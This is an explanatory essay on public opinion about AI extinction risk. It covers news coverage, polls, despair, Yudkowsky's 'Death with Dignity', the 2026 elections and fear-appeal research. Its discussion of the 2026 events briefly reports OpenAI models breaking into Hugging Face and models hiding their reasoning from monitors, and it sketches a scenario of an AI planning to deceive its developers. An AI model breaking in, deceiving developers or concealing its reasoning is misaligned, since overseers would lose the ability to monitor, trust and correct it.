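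Coverage also varies with a news outlet's politics. In the 27-country sample, 9.1% of right-leaning outlets' articles about harms mentioned existential risk, compared with 6.8% of left-leaning outlets' articles. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, found that when right-leaning American outlets wrote about the safety of AI systems, they tended to raise extinction or loss of control over civilization. Left-leaning American outlets wrote more about systems that don't work well enough, for example because users can easily get around ChatGPT's guardrails. Readers of different outlets may therefore have different problems in mind when they think about "AI safety".

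### Whom journalists quote

Many of the people who explain AI in the news work for companies that sell it. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* found that 67% of the people quoted in the *New York Times* coverage it examined worked in the commercial tech industry. The newspaper typically turned to industry insiders as experts on what a technology could do, and presented academics and people from nonprofits as sceptics regardless of what they claimed.

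German newspapers were more balanced. *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?* (Lüders, Promies and colleagues, 2026) examines articles on ChatGPT and similar tools in ten newspapers from November 2022 to April 2024. Scientists appeared nearly as often as entrepreneurs. But most of the expertise in the articles was practical experience of developing AI, and few of the people quoted could independently assess how the technology works. One of the tests in Goldman's *Experts* is whether an expert has something to gain, and readers who apply it to this coverage will often find that the expert does.

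A few executives get most of the media attention. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, by the media-monitoring company Carma, covers 12,000 articles published in 2025. Among AI leaders, Sam Altman of OpenAI received 33% of the coverage, Elon Musk 27%, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia 13% and Amodei 4%.

Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* criticizes journalists for repeating the industry's promises, but industry executives have also issued warnings. Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction, Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and Amodei has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios. A newspaper that relies on industry sources can therefore spread both hype and fear, sometimes in the same interview.

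### What science fiction does

People on both sides of the debate blame films for what the public thinks about AI. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports on interviews in which experts said that Hollywood and science fiction had made views of AI more polarized and drawn attention away from what the technology can do now. One academic observed that vivid stories in popular books make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean it is the greatest risk. The experts know these stories well, but they were giving their opinion of how the stories affect other people.

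*Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which one group read stories about AI in healthcare, another read and discussed them, and a control group did neither. Everyone then named possible harms, which the researchers sorted into 17 types. In the control group, nearly 80% of the answers fell into three types: worse health, loss of a service, and loss of privacy. Only people who had discussed the stories named political and cultural harms.

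The researchers measured the variety of answers with Shannon entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of answers that fall into a given type, and the sum covers all the types. It is easier to interpret as 2^*H*, the number of equally common types that would give the same variety. *H* was 2.33 in the control group, 2.93 among those who only read, and 3.70 among those who also discussed the stories. That is equivalent to about 5, 8 and 13 types. Discussion therefore widened people's ideas more than reading alone did.

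These stories helped people think of more harms, but a person can think of a harm without finding it likely. If films about killer robots work the same way, they could explain why someone lists AI among the possible causes of extinction, but not why that person puts the chance at 10% instead of 0.1%.

Films could lower people's estimates. Film robots usually have bodies and hate humans, but the argument for AI risk requires neither. Someone who pictures a film robot when they hear the argument may decide that such a robot is implausible and think they have answered the argument. When Rethink Priorities asked people why they disagreed with the extinction statement, few gave science fiction as their reason, but people don't always know what has influenced them.

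Comparing science fiction fans with everyone else wouldn't show whether films change people's estimates of AI risk, because people who already find dangerous AI plausible may prefer films about it. A better study would choose at random who watches a film, then ask everyone for estimates that evening and again some months later.

### The incidents and warnings of 2026

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 2026, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March.

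The headline overstates the evidence for a rise. Each poll had a margin of error of about 3 points, so the difference between two polls has a margin of about 4 (3 × √2), and the whole rise could be due to chance. The question was also about AI's impact now, and a person could become convinced that AI may kill everyone in ten years and still think it is doing more good than harm today.

Polls about extinction are more relevant, but few asked the same question before and after the events. The Express Tribune described Politico's September poll as coming "in the wake of warnings from industry figures". Two thirds of respondents saw a danger to humanity, but without an earlier answer to the same question, nobody can tell how many of them already saw it before the warnings.

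Many people probably believed AI was dangerous before any model broke into Hugging Face. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News, in which 53% of 1,770 adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. YouGov had found 44% for a similar question in 2023. If the two questions are comparable, belief in the danger had grown well before the break-in. But The Argument's poll in June 2026 found that only 27% thought extinction from AI likely. Differences between pollsters can evidently be larger than any likely effect of the news.

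YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares polls from 2023 and September 2026. The share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Because the polls were three years apart, they can't show how much of the liberals' increase, if any, was due to the events of 2026.

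The conservatives' figure is harder to reconcile with the idea that frightening news makes people afraid. Conservatives lived through the same break-ins and resignations, and at least until late 2024, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones. People may respond less to how often they read about a danger than to whether politicians and friends they trust take it seriously. In 2023, an online forum contributor with a background in cognitive psychology warned that AI could follow climate change, where much of the public became more sceptical even as scientists came to agree. Conservatives have not become more sceptical of AI risk on YouGov's measure, but the gap between left and right has grown.

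The best evidence that events changed people's minds comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, which found that more Americans named AI as a risk without prompting after the summer than before it. The increase could reflect what was in the news that week, just as people may list pandemics more often during an outbreak. Interviewing the same people again after a month with little AI news would show how much of the increase lasts.

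It would also help to know which news people were responding to. The break-in at Hugging Face was evidence about how AI systems behave, and Coxon's resignation about what someone who had worked on them believed. A person who had already heard that many researchers put the risk at 10% learned little from one more worried researcher, but might reasonably have changed their estimate after the break-in.

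## Why a risk that seems real can come to seem hopeless

Some people who come to believe in AI risk also conclude that nobody can prevent the catastrophe. The content writer who compared experts' estimates to thirty diagnoses found it hard to save money or look for a better job. There is little evidence that she is typical of intelligent people outside the field.

### How many people see no hope?

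No pollster seems to have asked whether humanity can still avoid a catastrophe from AI and then compared the answers by education. The closest question is from the May poll by CBS News (2026), which covered whether government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. Two thirds of adults doubted it, with 47% answering "probably will not" and 20% "certainly will not". CBS broke the answers down by education only for white adults, among whom 72% of those with a four-year degree were doubtful, compared with 67% of those without one. A five-point gap between groups of this size could easily be due to chance. Eom and colleagues likewise found no difference between the least and the most educated people in how many thought AI very risky.

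In the poll by Yahoo/YouGov (2025), 53% of Americans thought AI likely to destroy humanity, but only 20% thought this very likely. 63% also thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it, yet 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least 24% must have given both answers, which are hard to reconcile. The simplest explanation is that many people call a prediction "somewhat likely" when they mean only that it could happen. The pollsters broke these answers down by income but not by education.

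In *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, Guingrich and Graziano surveyed 402 US residents, half of whom had first talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes (Hedrih, 2026). Most participants rejected the idea of an AI apocalypse, disagreeing with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". People who were lonelier or more neurotic (prone to anxiety and low mood) were more pessimistic about AI's large-scale impact. Agreeable people, confident and sociable people, and those who liked technology were more optimistic.

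This study is weak evidence about opinion today, because its data are from June 2023. It also measured whether people worried about AI, but not whether they thought anything would help. The link with neuroticism and loneliness suggests that temperament affects how people see AI, though worry about AI could also make someone more anxious. Neither explanation is evidence for or against the danger being real.

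Some pessimism about AI may reflect pessimism about society in general. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* cites the psychologist Tali Sharot, who finds that people tend to be optimistic about their own future and pessimistic about their country's. The Yahoo/YouGov answers fit this pattern, since 47% expected AI to be mostly negative for humanity but only 32% expected it to be mostly negative for their own lives. Many Americans also expect the world to end for reasons unrelated to AI. Matthew Billet, a psychologist quoted in UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, calls such beliefs "surprisingly common across America".

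Billet's team built a questionnaire that could help measure how common hopelessness is. According to PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, it separately measures how soon people expect the world to end, whether they think humans or a god will cause it, how much influence they feel they have over it, and whether they think it will be good or bad. A version about AI could distinguish people who think the danger is near from people who think they can do nothing about it.

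Other polls show a lot of pessimism, but also anger and demands for regulation, which don't fit well with resignation. In a May 2026 poll reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), 51% were pessimistic about AI's effects on society and 25% were optimistic. Rutgers found that the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. People are usually angry at someone who could have acted differently. Earlier in 2026, 65% of adults told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI. People who think regulation is useless would be unlikely to say that. But many of those adults may have been thinking of everyday harms, and a person can hope for better privacy laws while despairing about superintelligence.

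The belief that intelligent non-experts often see no hope rests mostly on anecdotes, largely from forums about AI risk. People who have lost hope have more reason to post there than people who have lost interest. Still, those who do despair usually have reasons, some of them good.

### It only has to happen once

A person can despair about the long run without thinking AI very dangerous in any particular year, because a catastrophe that ends humanity has to happen only once. If the hazard rate is *h* every year, the chance of surviving *n* years is

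(1 − *h*)^*n*.

At a constant risk of 1% a year, roughly the lowest that Hubinger's estimate implies, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving 100 years and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500.

The calculation is correct, but it assumes that AI will be as dangerous in 2500 as it is now. Suppose instead that the hazard falls smoothly, halving every *T* years. All the future risk then adds up to a finite amount, and the chance of surviving for ever is about

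e^(−*hT* / ln 2),

where *h* is now the hazard at the start. With a starting hazard of 1% that halves every 50 years, the exponent is −0.72 and the chance is about 49%.

| Starting at 1% a year, the hazard halves every | Chance of surviving 100 years | 500 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| 25 years | 71% | 70% | 70% |
| 50 years | 58% | 49% | 49% |
| 100 years | 49% | 25% | 24% |
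| Never | 37% | under 1% | 0% |

A high risk today can still leave a decent long-run chance of avoiding catastrophe if the risk falls quickly. A hazard that starts at 5% a year and halves every ten years also gives about 49%, because the result depends only on the starting hazard *h* multiplied by the halving time *T*.

Despair about the long run depends on the assumption that the annual risk doesn't fall, or falls too slowly. If the risk were 1% in the first year, 1/2% in the second, 1/3% in the third and so on, humanity's chance of surviving for ever would be zero, but its chance of lasting a million years would be 87%. A zero chance of surviving for ever therefore isn't always a reason to despair.

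Uncertainty about the hazard also makes the long run look better. Someone might think it equally likely that AI poses no danger and that it poses a 2% danger every year. Their chance of surviving 500 years is about 50%, because there is an even chance that no risk accumulates. A constant 1% annual danger, the average of the two, would make that chance less than 1%.

Nobody knows how the hazard will change. It could fall if researchers find a reliable, reusable way to align AI systems, or if trustworthy systems help people catch dangerous ones. It could rise if computing power becomes so cheap that thousands of groups can build a superintelligence. The arithmetic also has little bearing on the pessimism of someone who expects the first superintelligence to kill everyone, because that pessimism depends on a single large risk rather than centuries of small ones.

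People can also make either catastrophe or survival look unlikely by multiplying probabilities. If a catastrophe requires six things to happen, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe is 26%. The same calculation gives a 26% chance of survival if survival requires six such things. Carlsmith has estimated the risk by multiplying a series of steps that lead to catastrophe, and Soares objects that this method is biased towards low answers. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who is sceptical of very high estimates, complains of social pressure to accept that objection outright instead of giving it some weight. He has a point, since whether catastrophe or survival requires more things to happen depends on facts about AI and governments, which can't be learned from multiplication alone.

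### "The genie is out of the bottle"

Some people with influence over AI also support fatalism about it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examined six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, testified that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", since anyone can obtain published algorithms and send software around the world. Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Sam Altman described a choice between giving society time to get used to AI and building a powerful system in secret before releasing it all at once, but didn't include the option of not building it.

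Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, applied this view to policy. He noted that some experts had called for a pause in AI development, but said, "I don't think it's going to happen". He compared the situation to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcement.

Leach argues that senators adopted the industry's idea of inevitability. The order of events supports this only in part, because Booker mentioned the genie at the first hearing and Dally didn't testify until the third. Leach also selected representative statements instead of counting them, so the study can't show how widely senators shared the belief. It does show that a senator in charge of AI oversight dismissed a pause as unrealistic while his witnesses included experts who had asked for one, such as Bengio and Russell.

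Dally was right about existing software, because nobody can recall a program that people have already copied. But the most capable models require vast amounts of data, energy and equipment, which, as Leach points out, only a few companies control. A government that wanted to stop the next generation of models could therefore identify the companies able to build them.

Leach argues that AI companies contradict themselves when they call AI unstoppable but warn that strict rules would hold it back. The companies could reply that strict American rules would hold back American companies while AI development continued elsewhere. Their argument would then be about foreign competition, a problem that an agreement between countries could in principle remove.

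Blumenthal's remark, unlike a weather forecast, can also help bring about what it predicts. If each senator opposes a pause only because the others seem unlikely to vote for one, there will be no pause, even if most of them would like one. A non-expert who hears a senator call a pause unrealistic may take it as information about the technology, but it mostly reflects how senators expect each other to vote.

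Cal Newport, a computer scientist, blames the companies for this impression. In *Dear AI Companies*, he asks them to stop posing as "reluctant stewards of an inevitable technology" and to behave like ordinary makers of consumer products. This is a fair criticism of anyone who presents a business decision as inevitable. He also thinks the companies can build very useful products without moving towards catastrophe. But he is referring to products built on today's generative AI, and the leading companies are trying to build something much more capable.

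### Rivals who won't stop

Even someone who thinks people *could* stop building dangerous AI may doubt that they will. Each company has a reason to continue if it expects its rivals to continue, because stopping alone would cost it money and might not make anyone safer. Suppose five companies can build a dangerous system and each has an 80% chance of deciding to stop. If they decide independently, the chance that all five stop is about 33%.

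Companies don't have to decide independently, though. One law could bind all five, and a company that would gladly stop if the others did needs only a way to check that they have. A company that would rather keep going alone is harder to deal with, because it will stop only if continuing would leave it worse off. The situation looks much more hopeless to a pessimist who has the second kind of company in mind.

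The same problem arises between countries, which have no government above them. Optimists often point to treaties on nuclear weapons. A critic in one online discussion replies that the great powers signed those treaties after building large arsenals, and were allowed to keep enough weapons to destroy the world. An agreement on superintelligence would require them to forgo a weapon that nobody yet had. If nuclear weapons didn't exist, the critic would want the United States to get them as soon as possible, in case another country was building them in secret.

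This is a serious objection to the comparison, but a nuclear bomb doesn't act against its owner. A government that believed it would lose control of a superintelligence would have a selfish reason not to build one, even if its rivals were untrustworthy. A treaty's prospects therefore depend partly on whether governments accept the argument for AI risk. If they see superintelligence as a weapon that obeys whoever builds it first, they will race to build it.

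AI risk can seem hopeless to people who don't trust AI companies to restrain themselves or the government to restrain them. In the CBS poll, 78% of Americans thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, and 67% doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use, so at least 45% held both views. But the public still has some trust in both. In the same poll, 71% thought companies were also trying to make scientific and medical advances. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a January 2026 Fox News poll in which 36% of voters were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly.

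Distrust of companies and governments is a good reason to expect them to behave badly if left alone. It is a weaker reason to think that nothing could change their behaviour, because both have often accepted safety rules they had resisted.

### When every pressure seems unlimited

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, thinks that outcomes usually depend on how large the opposing forces are. She suspects that much thinking about AI risk ignores this, and that "any force that isn't zero is taken to be arbitrarily intense". People who think this way conclude that if companies have some incentive to build AI, no disincentive can matter. They also treat a delay as worthless if it can't last forever, and a regulation as useless if it can't stop every dangerous project. Grace calls her suspicion a weak guess and admits that it may be unfair.

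An invented example shows when she is right. Ten projects are trying to build a superintelligence, and each has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is about 65%. A leaky regulation that stops only nine of the ten would still cut the risk to 10%.

If every project is certain to end in catastrophe, however, stopping nine of them only delays it. The most pessimistic people see superintelligence roughly this way. They believe that any superintelligence built with present methods would be fatal, so they aren't necessarily making Grace's mistake when they dismiss partial measures. A non-expert who puts the danger at 10% or 20% doesn't share that belief, so it gives them no reason to dismiss those measures. Even on the pessimists' view, delay has some value because it gives researchers more time to work and governments more time to agree.

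Sempere suggests that arguments for hopelessness may look stronger than they are because no community has put as much effort into finding arguments against AI risk as the worried community has put into finding arguments for it. He also notices that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of that community lives, tend to raise their risk estimates, and he suspects social pressure. He thinks an estimate of 70% or 80% within our lifetimes is probably wrong.

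One reply to Sempere is that people have argued about AI risk for so long that neither side is likely to have missed an important argument. Another is that social pressure outside the community discourages people from taking the risk seriously, because talk of AI killing everyone sounds weird. Both replies are reasonable, but a newcomer who reads for a month will mostly find long, careful texts by people worried enough to write them, and may mistake the lack of equally long replies for a lack of good ones.

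### Mourning a familiar world

Some of what people call fear of AI may really be fear of a changed future. The economist Robin Hanson argues this in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023). In his experience, most people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes it in detail, and then they become deeply uncomfortable. They usually comfort themselves by thinking it is all science fiction, but ChatGPT made that harder.

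Hanson thinks our descendants won't share our values, with or without AI. He assumes that human cultures can vary enormously, that they have changed about as fast as technology and the economy, and that technology and the economy will soon change more than fifty times faster. At fifty times the present pace, a person would live through a thousand years of change in twenty years. Our descendants would then have values very different from ours, and they might become more powerful than us while we were still alive. Hanson asks why people find this so much less frightening than AI with different values.

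The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) suggests that many people have this kind of unease. In its survey, 59% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed", and 64% agreed that it would make it too difficult to tell what is human. Yet more expected it to make life better for the average person (45%) than worse (35%), so discomfort with change doesn't always lead to pessimism.

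A reader of Hanson's post objected that he and his friends generally welcome new technology and fear only superhuman AI. He also noticed that Hanson's list of differences between the two futures doesn't highlight that all humans die in one of them. Hanson replied that his critics presume human descendants would share more of our values but can't explain why. One possible explanation is that even people with strange values need air, food and a habitable planet, and a machine doesn't.

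Hanson's account may explain some people's fear, but that doesn't mean the fear is mistaken. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he adds that ignorance about future AI makes the fear worse, and that he would rather wait to deal with problems until we understand them. Waiting is sensible only if people can still correct the first serious problem after it happens.

His account is more useful for understanding hopelessness. Someone who mainly dreads the loss of a familiar world will get no comfort from alignment research, because an AI that did exactly what people wanted would also transform the world. This person may be right that nobody can stop the change. That doesn't mean everyone will die, but hopelessness about losing a familiar world may feel much the same as hopelessness about human extinction.

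### "Death with Dignity"

The best-known statement of hopelessness comes from Yudkowsky, who had worked on the problem for two decades. On April 1, 2022, he announced that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had adopted a "Death with Dignity" strategy. The announcement of a new strategy was an April Fool's joke, but most of the text was serious. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard.

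His case is stronger than a general feeling of doom because it describes how each safeguard would fail. Suppose researchers who study the inside of an AI system find signs that it may be planning to deceive its developers. They can warn the managers, but they don't know how to build a system that wouldn't do this. The managers can't be sure the warning is correct, and rival companies are close behind, so the managers continue the work. Even if the two most careful companies stopped, a third would build the same thing about a year later.

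Yudkowsky also rejects the hope that people may be wrong in a way that turns out to help them, because most surprises in a difficult engineering project are bad. When engineers misunderstand something basic about a rocket, it usually explodes instead of flying further than planned. They can redesign a rocket after it explodes, but developers couldn't fully test a superintelligence in advance and might not survive the first failure.

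A more recent version of this argument compares alignment with the Apollo programme. Engineers landed people on the Moon because they treated the problem as hard and worked through every way the mission could fail. AI companies aren't working like that, so if they solve alignment without changing their approach, it will be by luck. Its proponent doesn't see how the risk could be below 25%. But that figure assumes the companies keep working as they do now, so someone who accepts it has a reason to try to change how they work.

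Events in 2026 support part of Yudkowsky's scenario. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have described models that hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them, which makes a clear warning less likely. But while the managers in his scenario carry on, Anthropic has said that it may hold back, and its chief executive has asked the whole industry to slow down. It is still unknown whether they will do so when it means losing the lead.

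Yudkowsky didn't recommend giving up. He proposed that people measure their efforts by how much they improve humanity's odds, on a logarithmic scale. If *p* is the chance of survival, the measure is

log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

and each doubling of the odds adds one point of "dignity". This makes small improvements visible when *p* is tiny. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% hardly matters on an ordinary scale, but it is worth one point, the same as going from 50% to 67%. Ten doublings, starting at 0.1%, would bring the chance of survival to just over 50%. Yudkowsky acknowledged that enough points would mean survival, and told readers not to count on it.

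He also warned against desperate schemes. People who tell themselves "we're all dead anyway unless this works" stop checking whether it will work, and then make another such assumption. If two of these assumptions are independent and each has a 10% chance of being true, the person is planning for a world with a 1% chance of existing.

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains that the slogan was meant to keep people working even when they saw no decent chance of success. MIRI went on to seek a political solution, and Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, gives its objective as convincing the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. MIRI's *The Problem*, a later introduction to extinction risk, is for newcomers, whom MIRI would have little reason to recruit if it had no hope.

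*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to Yudkowsky, accepts his outlook for the sake of argument but rejects his slogan. It points out that "dying with dignity" usually refers to terminally ill people who accept their death. Its alternative comes from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, in which a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game. A good player in that position knows that defeat is likely and plans for drawing one of those cards.

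Several readers answered that nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive AI, whereas a card player knows which cards are left in the deck. Someone who wrongly believes they have found the only way out could act recklessly and ruin a better one. Another reader doubted the advice would work for a hundred people acting separately, because they might get in each other's way. The post's author agreed that people first have to look for outs, but worried more that constant talk of failure would stop them from looking.

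Others dispute the outlook itself. One critic complained that Yudkowsky lists many ways AI could kill everyone without showing why an imperfectly aligned system would almost always do so. The critic also expected that researchers could still work on alignment for a period after the first human-level AI. Defenders of the pessimistic view answer that extra time lowers the risk only if researchers use it to solve the problem, and that developers still don't understand what happens inside their systems.

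Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who has worked on AI risk, takes a middle position in *Success without dignity*. He hasn't heard a conclusive argument for doom, and he can imagine humanity succeeding even if it handles the problem badly. In his scenario, developers first build powerful but safe systems that are about as capable as humans. He concedes that many people will find this vague and wishful, and that it is easy to name ways it could fail.

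Karnofsky describes a way to survive that needs only ordinary competence and some luck. His account is a useful reply to someone who believes that survival would take a miracle, though it doesn't show that success is likely. Yudkowsky would say that plans that look like they might work nearly always fail in a field like this one. The two men have read the same arguments and know many of the same researchers, but they still disagree about how often ordinary competence and luck are enough.

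## Why fear of extinction seldom becomes a priority

Most people who think AI may end humanity keep worrying about everyday matters such as food prices rather than falling into despair. In The Argument's 2026 poll of registered voters, 27% thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Jain reports that 25% of respondents thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two.

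This means about 2% of voters both expected extinction and gave AI priority, while the other 4% who gave it priority did not think extinction likely. AI was a top issue for about 7% of the voters who expected it to end humanity and about 5% of everyone else. Both figures are rough because of rounding, and the difference could be zero. Expecting extinction seems to have had little effect on whether voters gave AI priority.

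The poll's headline overstates the result by describing the 25% as people who "don't care", since a voter can care a lot about the issue they rank third.

The gap may exist partly because some of the 27% gave a shallow answer to a question they had never considered. Others may think the danger is distant. Rethink Priorities found that far fewer people thought extinction likely within 10 years than within 50. Someone who expects a disaster in 2070 may still want this year's candidates to focus on immediate problems such as rent.

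Other problems are also more pressing and more certain, such as an electricity bill that a family can't pay this month. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1,012 likely voters chose the two biggest issues facing the country from a list, and 46% chose the cost of living while 4% chose AI.

Finally, voters may doubt that anyone would act. A person who trusts neither party on AI has no reason to base a vote on it, however frightened they are. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) found that 79% of the public worried that the government had no plan for the displacement of entire industries. That question was about jobs, but people are unlikely to expect a better plan for extinction.

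Jain thinks the danger will seem theoretical to people until they see AI affecting their own lives, and that opinion can then change fast. Voters in his poll opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, where workers are already most exposed to AI. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will make AI a priority. If the first real crisis is a loss of control over AI, it will be too late for voters to respond at an election.

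The poll can't show which explanation is right. A pollster could find out by asking the 25% how soon they expect extinction, how sure they are, and whether they think anything would prevent it.

### AI in the November 2026 elections

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face a month after The Argument's poll, and Coxon resigned in September. Neither event made AI a top issue. In an October *New York Times*/Siena poll that let voters name any issue as the most important for their vote, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres, which put the subject joint 19th, while 22% named the economy (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Was this the AI election?*, 2026). In NBC's exit poll, however, 56% of voters said AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote (Gage, *The AI Factions*, 2026). Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) uses the exit polls to argue that the issue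 did matter.

| What pollsters asked | Poll | Share choosing AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Most important issue for your vote, in your own words | *New York Times*/Siena, in Hashim and colleagues | under 0.5% |
| Most important problem facing the country | Reuters/Ipsos, in Hashim and colleagues | 3% |
| Most important issue facing the country | NBC, October, in Reason | 3% |
| Two biggest issues facing the country | Echelon Insights, June | 4% |
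| Two top issues | The Argument, in Jain, May–June | 6% |
| Whether it was a crucial or major factor in your vote | NBC exit poll, in Gage | 56% |

These results are compatible, because a voter can have several major factors but only one top issue. The exit poll also used a prompted question, while the *New York Times* poll used an unprompted one. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important one.

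Opposition to data centres is a poor measure of how much people fear extinction. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, but they objected to electricity bills, water use and environmental damage. Some people in focus groups called the buildings "soulless". Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told a panel that voters weren't angry about any one thing AI had done, but felt that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control". This is a kind of fear of losing control, but it isn't about superintelligence.

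Sources disagree on whether AI changed any election results. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping the Democrats win. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) argues that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't, perhaps because Republicans had also turned against them. The Democrats won so widely, and for so many reasons, that nobody can isolate the effect of AI.

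One campaign advertisement in Montana featured the alignment researcher Christiano warning that AI might cause extinction. According to Gage, groups that favour AI safety or oppose the industry spent $44.4 million, while the industry's allies spent $27.9 million. Two of the groups in the first camp targeted 11 candidates, all of whom lost, though the results alone don't establish why.

An issue can affect politics without being a priority for most voters. Brad Carson, who leads a network of campaign groups for AI safety, says politics is "about stitching together intense voters". Hashim and colleagues compare AI with gun safety and abortion, which have never been among most voters' top five issues but have swung elections because some voters care about little else. AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in a survey described by Gizmodo, but its importance had risen the most. Hashim expects Congress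 to pass a strong AI law in 2027, mainly because the Democrats' majorities are so large. Politicians who take extinction seriously may therefore act before voters demand it.

### Threat first, then efficacy

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why some frightening health messages change behaviour and others fail. It describes what a person does with a warning:

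1. The person judges the threat: how bad it would be, and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor or remote, they ignore the warning and go no further.
2. If the threat seems serious, they become afraid and judge efficacy: whether the recommended response would work, and whether they could carry it out.
3. If efficacy seems high, they act to reduce the danger. If it seems low, they act to reduce their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or resenting whoever raised it.

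A smoker who fears cancer will try to quit if she believes she can. If she is just as afraid but five failed attempts have convinced her that she can't, she may stop reading about cancer instead.

Under this model, voters may rank AI low for two different reasons. One voter stops at the first step because extinction seems remote. Another finds extinction plausible but sees no way to prevent it, and so avoids the subject. A poll that asks only for top issues will not distinguish between them. More evidence of danger might persuade the first voter to take the risk seriously, but it could make the second avoid the subject even more.

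The prediction about denial is the weaker part of the model. In 2015, the psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum and her colleagues combined the results of more than a hundred papers on frightening messages. Such messages worked better if they also told people what they could do, as Witte would expect. But messages without that advice didn't backfire on average.

AI also differs from smoking in that nobody can remove the danger alone. To act, a person has to believe that governments or companies can deal with it and that their own small contribution is worth making. Climate change is a closer comparison. In American surveys published in 2019, Jennifer Marlon, a climate researcher at Yale, and her colleagues found that people who thought climate change was beyond human control were less supportive of climate policies and less willing to act politically, but people who merely doubted that enough others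 would do their part were more willing to act.

If the same holds for AI, it matters whether someone thinks humanity *can't* stop a catastrophe or probably *won't*. The second belief can be a reason to help prevent one. Marlon's results are correlations, though, and people who dislike climate policies may call the problem hopeless because that excuses them from supporting any.

To test the model on AI, researchers would need to show people the same account of extinction risk, with or without a credible plan for preventing it, and then measure what they do over the following weeks. Campaigners have mostly tested which subject to talk about instead.

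### Which messages move people

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. Forcing a choice keeps people from rating every message highly.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

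The researchers work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilize the public on AI. They take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want it to come last. But an earlier Seismic survey had already found that people worried about jobs and relationships, and the new result supports the campaign strategy the paper recommends.

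The method measures only relative appeal, so a message that ranks last of six can still persuade many people, and even a top ranking doesn't show that a message would lead anyone to act. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said on a theme, and one odd message, about AI as a therapist, lowered the whole mental health score.

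Trippenbach and colleagues think that warnings of extinction fail partly because people avoid thinking about death, and partly because nothing in their lives resembles an AI takeover, but the test measured neither explanation. The paper's own example of a successful warning, the 1983 nuclear war film *The Day After*, counts against the first explanation because it changed public opinion even though it was about mass death. The researchers reply that viewers knew of Hiroshima, and that many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This is a good reply, but it suggests that people can face the thought of mass death if they can picture how it would happen.

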